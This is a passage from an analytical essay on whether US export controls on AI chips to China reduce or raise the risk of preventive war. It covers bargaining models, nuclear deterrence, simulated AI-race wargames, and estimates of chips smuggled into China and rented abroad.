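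### What denial costs

Sanctions that hurt both sides use up some of the bargaining surplus that makes peace possible. In the table, the cap at 0.6 gives a total of 0.936, which leaves a margin of 0.064. If maintaining the cap costs the two states together more than 6.4 per cent of the prize in every round, through lost sales, duplicate factories and enforcement, the denier has a motive to attack even though the cap is holding.

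Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, treats sanctions, arms races, proxy conflicts and war as partial substitutes, all of them costly, that states can turn to when they fail to reach a bargain. Coe argues that war occurs only when it is the most cost-effective of these, and that peace can leave both sides worse off than war would. Coe attributes the 2003 invasion of Iraq to the costs of arming, meaning expensive attempts to shift the balance of power, and the civil conflicts inside Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War to the costs of sanctions and similar pressure. On this view, a government that chooses denial over war has compared their costs, and it may choose differently if denial becomes more costly or war less so.

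Denial can itself leave countries with less to lose in a war, because war destroys trade between them and denial has already reduced it. In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) used a model of diplomacy, war and trade to study Russia and Ukraine. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine cut back its economic ties with Russia. Mayer and colleagues found that this decoupling left Ukraine with less to lose from a war but also made war more likely.

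Decoupling can undo a cap in the same way in the running example. If it reduced what war destroys from 20 per cent of the prize to below about 14.5 per cent, the total for the cap at 0.6 would rise above 1, and the denier would still prefer to fight even though the controls had held the rival to the intended level. Chips are only one part of the trade between the United States and China, so chip controls alone would probably not do this, but a wider decoupling that began with chips might.

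### Judging denial by what would have happened

McCormack and Pascoe conclude from their model that sanctions meant to preserve the status quo should be judged against what would have happened without them. Comparing conditions before and after the sanctions is misleading, because the government that imposed them may end up worse off than when it started and still have gained from them.

The running example shows why the rule is sound. Suppose controls cap the rival's chance of winning at 0.6, up from 0.4. Without them it would have reached 0.7 and the declining state would have attacked. The controls therefore prevented a war, even though someone comparing only before and after would see the rival's chance rise by half and conclude that the policy had failed. By the same reasoning, the growth of China's chip industry since 2022 does not by itself show that American controls have failed.

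But almost any outcome can be defended this way. The Digest applied the rule to the sanctions that Western governments imposed on Russia after 2014, and judged that they had so far prevented a large escalation. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A defender of the sanctions can reply that the invasion would otherwise have come sooner, and a critic can cite Mayer and colleagues' finding that decoupling made war more likely, but both claims depend on what would have happened without the sanctions.

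Peace is also weak evidence that chip controls prevent war if war was unlikely without them. Suppose the chance of an American preventive attack on China over ten years is 5 per cent without the controls and 1 per cent with them. The controls would then remove four fifths of the risk. But ten years of peace would be 95 per cent likely without that effect and 99 per cent likely with it. Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the controls had this effect would, after a peaceful decade, think it 51 per cent likely.

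Records of what leaders intended would be stronger evidence. Documents showing that a government seriously considered attacking, then dropped the idea because controls had changed its forecast, would directly support McCormack and Pascoe's mechanism. Sullivan's 2022 speech offers no such support. A government could also make its own policy testable by recording a forecast before it imposes controls, since one made afterwards is much easier to adjust. The forecast would state how much compute the government expects its rival to have in five years with and without the controls.

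Formal theory offers another way to construct the missing comparison. *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, by Di Lonardo and Tyson, compares a model in which a state can use both sanctions and military intervention with a benchmark in which sanctions do not exist. It finds that sanctions can either substitute for military threats or complement them. Under some conditions, sanctions allow a threat of force to deter the target. Under others, they add less because the threat already deters it. The benchmark is clear because it is built into the theory, but the comparison does not show how often either condition holds in the world. Still, the finding is useful because denial and force are often treated as alternatives, when a government can impose controls and prepare for war at the same time.

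The historical record is even harder to interpret because, as Felbermayr and colleagues point out, governments choose when to impose sanctions. A successful threat may make sanctions unnecessary, and the success is then not counted as a case of sanctions. The events that prompt sanctions, such as wars and human rights abuses, also affect the economic outcomes that researchers attribute to the sanctions.

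### Denial as preparation for bargaining

Felbermayr and colleagues begin with Fearon's puzzle because sanctions, like war, waste resources that a bargain could save, yet more than 400 sanctions cases were active by mid-2022. They doubt that the commitment problem explains much by itself, because it is always present but conflict is rare. They also think models in which one side eliminates the other do not fit sanctions, which can affect outcomes only through bargaining.

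Their model has two periods. In each, two governments divide their resources between producing goods and preparing for economic warfare. To prepare, the sender might subsidise a monopoly on a critical technology or build the agencies that enforce export rules, and the target might stockpile materials or find other suppliers. The governments then either settle their dispute for that period or let sanctions decide it. Neither government can commit in the first period to the terms of a settlement in the second.

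In the last period the governments always settle, because sanctions would only destroy output and there is no later negotiation to influence. They may not settle in the first period, because winning a round of sanctions can increase a government's resolve, which in the model means how effectively it turns its preparations into leverage. That government then enters the second negotiation in a stronger position, which may be worth more to it than the output it loses to sanctions.

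Much of the gain is indirect. Evenly matched governments spend heavily on preparing for economic warfare, while lopsided ones spend little, because the weaker is unlikely to win and the stronger does not need to try hard. In the simplest model of such a contest, with a fixed prize of 100, two equally effective governments each spend 25, but if one is nine times as effective as the other, each spends 9. A round of sanctions that moved them from the first case to the second would save them a combined 32 in the next period. Because of this saving, both may gain from a costly round of sanctions, although they cannot get the same result by agreement.

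This gives a government a reason to deny chips even when it expects no concession in return, because the controls can strengthen its position in a later negotiation over AI, trade or territory. The model also implies that sanctions become less likely as their costs rise, and that rich governments are the most likely to use them because preparing for economic warfare costs them relatively less.

Felbermayr and colleagues' model contains no armies, so a government that loses the first round can compete only economically. It accepts its weaker position and cuts its spending. In Powell's model, a government that foresees the same loss of position can fight before it happens, so the prospect of the lopsided relationship that saves money in the first model gives the denied state a motive for war. Felbermayr and colleagues' result therefore explains well why a government might want to deny chips,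 but it is a poor guide to whether doing so is safe.

### How the denied state responds

A rising state decides how fast to build, though the examples so far treat its growth as outside its control. *Hassling* (Schram 2021) examines low-level military operations that a declining state can use to hold back a rising one without a full war. Export controls serve the same purpose without force. *When Deterrence Fails*, also by Schram, models a rising state that chooses its own pace without knowing how good its opponent is at such interference. In that model, a declining state with better means of interference can end up worse off because of how the rising state responds. If this carries over to export controls, more effective controls are not necessarily safer.

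A rising state also decides what to buy. Kustra (2022), in *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*, models a target that divides its income between ordinary goods and the resources it needs for a policy the sender dislikes, such as fissile material for a nuclear programme. Sanctions change the target's income and the prices it faces, and the target adjusts its spending in response.

A sanction reliably reduces the disputed policy only if it raises the price of the key resource and nothing else. Other kinds can backfire. If a sender makes luxury goods expensive, a dictator who used them to reward supporters may spend the money on secret police instead. If it embargoes conventional arms to hinder a nuclear programme, the target may decide that nuclear weapons are now better value. Cutting the target's income can also backfire, because some governments spend more on repression when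 their economies shrink.

Export controls on military technology are a reliable kind of sanction, and Kustra thinks researchers underrate them. Datasets of sanctions often leave them out because they apply to so many countries all the time. If the datasets included them, Kustra argues, scholars would have to reconsider their belief that sanctions rarely work. The controls still hurt a target that makes the restricted goods itself. Unless it is relatively good at producing them, it has to divert labour and money from things it does better. This loss may shrink as its new industry gains experience, but Kustra's model does not include that effect.

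Kustra also distinguishes sanctions meant to deter from sanctions meant to constrain. A deterrent comes with a demand, and if both sides understand each other, the sender never has to carry out the threat. A constraint limits what the target can do, so the sender has no reason to warn the target, which would only give it more time. Of the 1,412 cases in the main dataset of threatened and imposed sanctions, just over a third came without a threat. Constraining sanctions can also continue indefinitely, even when neither side has misjudged the other.

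States use sanctions to constrain a target, rather than to deter it, when the target would gain so much by breaking a promise that no later punishment could deter it. Kustra gives this as the reason for refusing to sell weapons technology to an enemy whatever assurances it offers. The same commitment problem can lead to preventive war, but here the state responds with an embargo. The broad chip controls of 2022 fit this description better than they fit deterrence, because the United States wanted the largest possible lead, which is not a demand that China could satisfy. Such controls also have no natural end, because they last as long as the sender distrusts what a stronger target would do.

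How well Kustra's reassuring result applies to chips depends on what the denier is worried about. If it wants to limit China's military use of AI, advanced chips are the key resource, and making them scarcer should reduce that use. If it is worried about China's chance of winning a war, as in Powell's model, chips are one resource among many, and China can move its spending to others. The embargo that pushes its target from conventional towards nuclear weapons is an awkward precedent for such a shift. A government that responded to a chip shortage by building more warheads would fall behind in AI but make any war far more destructive, which, in the bargaining model, makes war less tempting for both sides.

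## Whether nuclear-armed states would fight over AI

Chip denial can replace a war only if someone would otherwise have started one. In the running example, war destroys a fifth of the prize, but a war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, could destroy far more. Whether either would attack the other over AI depends on how likely its leaders think escalation is, how badly they expect to fare if they wait, and whether they believe a lead in AI could allow a state to disarm a nuclear power.

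### What nuclear weapons do to the model

In Powell's model, two states can always find a peaceful division if war would destroy at least half the prize. Even with the largest possible shift, which takes the rising state from certain defeat to certain victory, the declining state could secure at most half the prize by fighting now, and the rising state at most half by fighting later, so the prize is large enough to cover both claims. If the rising state starts with a 0.4 chance of winning, as in the running example, a deal is possible however large the shift once war would destroy about 36 per cent of the prize.

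A nuclear war would destroy cities that neither side was disputing. The damage could exceed the value of everything they were fighting over, in which case even a state that was sure to win would be better off not fighting.

However, bombing a rival's data centres would create a risk of nuclear war, not a certainty. Suppose that a conventional attack destroys 5 per cent of the prize and that a nuclear war, if one follows, destroys the rest. If the rival's chance of winning is about to jump to 0.7, the attack remains tempting as long as the risk of escalation is below about 17 per cent. If the rival is about to become certain of winning, the limit is about 32 per cent. Both figures favour the attacker, because they assume that a limited strike would settle the matter as fully as a war and that the losses from nuclear war would not exceed the value of the prize. Still, they show that nuclear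 weapons remove the motive to attack only if leaders think an attack is likely enough to escalate.

### Subjugation and disarmament

In the model, a defeated state receives no share, and nothing worse can happen to it. But leaders who expect defeat to bring foreign rule or their own overthrow may consider it far worse than receiving no share. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "trampling" for the extreme case, in which a state uses a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival. They think a government might risk nuclear war to avoid it.

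Extending the running example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that war today would leave the winner nothing worth having, and that the declining state has a 40 per cent chance of losing the war and being subjugated. If it waits, it will either be subjugated or keep half the prize. A patient state that assigns subjugation a value of zero never attacks. If subjugation is as bad as the whole prize is good, the state attacks once it thinks that waiting has more than a 60 per cent chance of ending in subjugation. If subjugation is five times as bad, the threshold drops to about 45 per cent. It never drops below 40 per cent, because war today already carries that much risk of subjugation.

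But nuclear ruin is also worse than nothing. In the same example, leaders who think ruin is as bad as subjugation never attack, even if they are certain they will be subjugated. They attack only if they think ruin is less than three fifths as bad as subjugation. Ruling party leaders who expected to lose power, and perhaps their lives, might think so even if most citizens would not.

The nuclear argument also fails if an AI lead would let the leader fight a later war with little damage to itself. A state that could destroy its opponent's nuclear forces, or intercept nearly all of them, could take almost everything by force, so it could not credibly promise to leave its opponent much. The table applies Powell's shorter test, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a rival that starts at 0.4.

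| Situation | War now destroys | War later destroys | Rival's later chance of winning | Total | Motive to attack now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 20% | 20% | 0.7 | 1.01 | Yes |
| Nuclear retaliation survives | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.78 | No |
| AI lead ends retaliation | 50% | 5% | 1 | 1.20 | Yes |
| The same, with a worse war now | 90% | 5% | 1 | 0.96 | No |

When the rival will soon be able to win with little loss, the declining state attacks unless war today would destroy more than about 84 per cent of the prize. So whether to expect a preventive war over AI depends heavily on whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation, or whether leaders think it could.

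### Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear power?

Thirty years after his article on why states fight, Fearon considered whether nuclear-armed states would fight over AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the volume. Fearon uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to include superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability, and he doubts that even superintelligence would undo the effects of nuclear weapons.

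The owner of such an AI would need either to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so Fearon does not see how even an excellent AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only for a while, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. The target could use decoys, systems cut off from outside networks, and random choices that no computer could predict. It could also get around a missile shield by delivering its weapons another way. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

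Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons do for a weak state. The country has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority has not stopped its weapons programme either. He infers that even massive growth driven by AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. If he is right, nuclear weapons keep the shift in power in Powell's model small, as well as making war destructive.

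Fearon leaves open the possibility that nuclear-armed states could fight. He compares their crises to auctions in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. AI could still help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent. If AI made existing nuclear forces less secure, it could also set off an arms race or make each side fear the other's first strike in a crisis.

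His most convincing point is that nobody could test a disarming strike, so a leader would have to stake the country on the first attempt. His argument is weaker on timing, because submarines and decoys take years to build and a fast enough advance in AI might not give the target that long.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm them may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if AI may have any power that physics allows, we can imagine endless threats and have no sensible way to choose a policy. That is a good reason for analysts to limit what they assume, but it may not reassure a government that has been told its rival is about to build an AI with unlimited power.

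### What might push leaders to attack

Karl Mueller, lead author of RAND's *Striking First*, argues in another chapter of the volume that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than when it arrives or what it can do. For the AI race to cause a war, leaders must acquire a motive to use force, and deterrence must then fail. Mueller thinks writers on AI have concentrated on the motive and paid too little attention to deterrence.

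*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), a RAND working paper, examines both. Its variables resemble Levy's four expectations but also include whether an attack would work. *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025), a newsletter, quotes the list from the paper's later version.

One variable is how AI is expected to shift power. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. If AI systems improve themselves and quickly change the military balance, that country may see an attack as its last chance. Another variable is how well an attack would work. A programme that depends on a few huge data centres is easier to destroy, whereas dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres would survive much better. The third is the harm the attacker could suffer, above all from a general war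 as bad as the defeat it fears. The last is how inevitable conflict seems, including the prospect that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting.

Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, keeps both judgements.

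Their comparison matters for chip policy because chip denial might replace an attack by the leading state. If the United States had AGI and China were about to get it, Washington could try to keep its monopoly by bombing Chinese data centres or by denying China chips. Burdette and Demelash's analysis suggests that preserving a monopoly is the more plausible of the two motives for attack, though both are unlikely. A state that already had AGI would know that AGI was possible, and might have gained new means of attack from it.

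According to Mueller, a preventive attack could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models or the people who build them, and the attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. He expects large attacks to be the easiest to deter, because the victim would know who was responsible and its threat to retaliate would be credible. Crippling the American AI industry by force would take far more than a few small strikes. A covert attack is harder to deter if the attacker expects to escape blame, though an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less.

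Mueller adds that China's leaders may not want to attack. They might let American firms reach AGI first, copy the results and try to use them better, in which case espionage would serve them better than sabotage. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

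Instead of attacking a rival or denying it chips, a country could make its own industry harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do this and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Resilience gives the other side little new reason to fight because, unlike chip denial, it does not make that side weaker. But American resilience would not reduce an American motive to attack China. China's data centres would have to be resilient too.

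### The argument that a race invites attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter such bids, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. Patell and Guest place them at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is.

A decisive strategic advantage would make the commitment problem as severe as it can be. Ordinarily, a state that breaks its word has to worry about how others will treat it later, but one with a decisive advantage could ignore them, so its earlier promises would not bind it. A rival might welcome a share of the wealth that superintelligence could create and still fight to stop it, because the winner could take that share away at any time.

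*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticizes those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The advantage would be decisive only if military power leapt ahead rather than growing gradually, and if the leader could defeat nuclear deterrence. If China accepted the same assumptions, it would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk war to stop it.

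Katzke and Futerman do not expect China to begin with an all-out nuclear attack, since retaliation could be as bad as the defeat it feared. China might instead try a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a few tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They call such an attack pre-emptive, although its motive would be preventive. The example above gives this argument some support, since it shows that an attack is tempting if the risk of escalation is low enough.

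They describe three conditions under which the United States could race without a significant risk of war. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, the United States might keep its progress secret, or China might think its chance of winning is too good to risk an attack. They find the first condition inconsistent with the reasons for racing and the second unlikely. The third requires a dangerously close race in which neither side can spare time for safety.

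Successful chip denial would rule out the third condition, because its purpose is to keep the race from being close. It might also make espionage less useful as an alternative to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals may keep up by stealing research and trained models, and that they have more reason to use force if they cannot. A country short of chips could still steal a model, but would find it harder to run many copies or train a successor. So if the assumptions that make a decisive lead attractive hold, denial could increase the risk of a Chinese attack even while reducing the risk of an American one.

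Katzke and Futerman assume without arguing that superintelligence would be decisive, so Fearon's chapter is more a reason to reject that premise than a rebuttal of their conclusion. Both can be right, because a race could be dangerous if AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, and AI might be unable to defeat it. As Mueller warns, leaders who mistakenly accepted the premise would still face the danger.

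Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that nuclear-armed states would fight over AI, and reasons to doubt that they would not. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be able to stop a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that policymakers can't be relied on to dismiss superintelligence.

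The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is also a precedent for denial. President Kennedy rejected an air strike and used a naval blockade to stop further deliveries of Soviet weapons while the two sides negotiated. He was willing to risk nuclear war, but he looked for a way to stop the shift in power without attacking first.

### What players did in simulated races

Before 2025, much of the evidence about how people might behave in an AI race came from the role-playing game Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

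Each game usually had four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", without knowing what the others had chosen. Teams could keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power. At least 39 of the games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

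The teams often split into an American and a Chinese bloc during races, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying the most advanced AI. Cyberattacks and espionage were widespread. Players sometimes struck hurried agreements near the end, but these often collapsed into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a direct war over AI. Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence that the runner-up in a race may attack.

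The games are weak evidence of how likely that is. Their designers wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI, and the three people who reported the patterns had helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and written the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these sources of bias. The violent endings are also a problem because players who know that a game will finish in ten minutes don't have to live with the retaliation, as a president who orders a strike would.

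RAND later ran exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to a newly developed AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. This fits Mueller's emphasis on beliefs. It also shows how people with the same information can disagree about whether to act, depending on what they think the technology is.

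### Not knowing how close the rival is

A government that fears a rival's AI programme has to decide whether and when to attack. If it attacks too early, it may start a war over a programme that would have failed, but the rival may succeed first if it waits too long.

Suppose being overtaken would do a state 100 units of harm, while attacking first would do it 20 units and would certainly work. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival's programme collapses or that a treaty ends the danger. With a discount factor of 0.95, the state would rather attack now than wait another year if it thinks the rival has more than about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding within that year. If attacking would do the state 80 units of harm, because it might lead to nuclear war, the threshold is about 61 per cent. A state should therefore wait longer for signs that the rival is close when an attack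 would do it more harm.

Uncertainty can then either cause an attack or prevent one. Suppose analysts see one chance in five that the rival is close to success. If it is close, it has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding this year, and if it is not, the chance is 2 per cent. Analysts who cannot tell which is true would put the overall chance at about 16 per cent. A state that could attack with little harm to itself would do so, although four times out of five the rival was nowhere near success. A state that expected an attack to bring it great harm would hold back, even in the one case in five where better intelligence would have led it to strike.

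Open war between nuclear-armed states would be so destructive that uncertainty about a rival's AI progress should usually restrain them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, similarly argues that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, but they fear that this could lead both sides to expect victory. IAPS, however, thinks China could follow American progress fairly well, because American projects probably cannot keep Chinese spies out.

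In her chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps considers a long period of ambiguity before AGI the main danger and thinks a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Judging by the numbers above, this seems to depend on the kind of attack. Better information would prevent needless sabotage, which carries little loss for the attacker, but it could also make a government confident enough to start a war that uncertainty would have prevented.

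Chip denial lowers the same estimate, the rival's chance of succeeding soon. If it cut that chance from 70 to 50 per cent a year, a state considering open war would wait, and each year of waiting would bring another chance that the danger passed. To remove the motive for sabotage, denial would have to push the rival's chance below 4 per cent. Denial is therefore a more plausible substitute for open war than for sabotage, which nuclear weapons also do less to deter. It also does nothing to reassure a Chinese government that is making the same calculation about American AI.

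## What the chip controls have done to China's computing power

Chip controls can affect the odds of winning a war only if they leave China with fewer advanced chips, and so less compute, than it would otherwise have. Less compute must then lead to weaker AI, and weaker AI must make China a less powerful state. Researchers can estimate the number of chips, though only within wide margins, and they can compare AI models. They still rely mostly on forecasts to judge how much a better model adds to a country's military or economic strength.

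### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

Before October 2022, American controls targeted chipmaking equipment or particular companies, such as Huawei. That month the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of all advanced chips with certain characteristics. It tightened and extended the rules in October 2023 and, as ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* recounts, again in December 2024. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a weaker chip called the H20 to comply. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for them.

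Washington then loosened the controls. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, although Beijing later restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began reviewing licence applications case by case under a new rule in January 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips remained banned, and a government memo reaffirmed the ban in May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

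Throughout this time, a Chinese company could usually rent the banned chips legally in a data centre abroad, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a data centre that uses advanced American chips needs a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion, though it exempts qualifying American companies. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

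Congress may go further. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported in November that the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the same practice. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expected more legislation in early December, including that bill and the MATCH bill.

### How chips still reach Chinese companies

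Licensed sales have been small. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the eleven months after Trump's announcement, or 4 per cent of what the IFP had thought possible. American policy is only part of the reason. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant. To the extent that China turned down chips it could have bought, the American controls did not cause its shortage.

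Smuggling has supplied far more. The median estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips with the combined processing speed of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, and close to what the American company xAI had at the time.

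Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left legitimate supply chains. It discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of such diversion comes to light. The second multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by the volume each handles. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because both methods rely on investigative journalism and include some of the same cases.

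Two cases also make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. In the other, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese customers, and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips. Epoch's model includes the possibility that no chips were smuggled through Megaspeed. The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

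Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on allegations. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, but it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is enough for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling.

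Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In October 2026, IFP estimated that rented chips provide about 24 per cent of Chinese AI companies' compute and smuggled chips about 22 per cent, according to Jeong Seung-pil (2026) in the Korean news site iNews24. Without the rented chips, the smuggled share rises to 29 per cent, close to Epoch's figure of a third. Rented and smuggled chips together therefore provide nearly half of the compute, through channels that the controls either failed to close or left open.

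The IFP also forecast how much compute Chinese companies would have at the end of 2027 if the trends before the November rule continued. The last column of the table excludes all rented chips, on the assumption that nothing replaces them.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2026 | End of 2027, earlier trend | End of 2027, no renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| In China | 3.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
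| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 | 6.0 |

Even with a perfectly enforced ban on renting, Chinese companies would have more compute at the end of 2027 than a year earlier, but the increase would be two thirds smaller than expected without the ban.

The actual loss will probably be smaller. The rule applies only above a threshold of about 750 H100s, it exempts some recommendation systems for shops and social media, and existing providers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop. Companies that can no longer rent chips also have more reason to smuggle them. Still, businesses seem to be taking the rule seriously so far. Within days, Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Jeong adds that Nvidia reportedly told its partners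 to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The United States plans to have 20 export-control officers abroad by the end of 2026, up from 8 the year before, and 65 a year later if Congress pays for them.

### The size of the compute gap

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing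 infrastructure.

Older figures can make the gap look smaller. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a threefold lead. It left out chips smuggled into China, but it also counted slow and fast chips equally, and American chips are faster on average.

The controls created only part of this gap. American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026). That figure leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends, but American companies would surely have bought more chips than Chinese ones even in an open market. By McCormack and Pascoe's standard, then, the gap between the 72 and 10 per cent shares overstates what denial has achieved.

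The gap was probably widening before November 2026. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity for AI doubles about every nine months worldwide. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it multiplies by 2.5 in a year, while China's compute multiplies by 1.9 on the IFP's earlier trend. China's share of the total would fall by about a quarter during 2027. Without rented compute, it would fall by almost half.

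Rhodium Group compares two American policies. Under the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the second, it strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times larger the compute installed in the United States would be than all the compute available to Chinese companies.

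| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 China's own factories would matter about as much as American policy, since a fivefold gap could arise under either policy. Rhodium thinks a policy between the two is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and partly because the president's advisers disagree.

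National totals can also mislead. CSIS argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for at least one laboratory to match the American leaders. This is plausible as long as leading American companies use a small part of their country's compute. If the top American laboratory used a tenth of the national total and China had a sixth as much compute overall, China could match it by giving a single laboratory 60 per cent of everything it had. If the American laboratory used a quarter, all of China's compute would not be enough. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the leading laboratories were not using most of the world's AI compute, but that they might take a much larger share within a few years.

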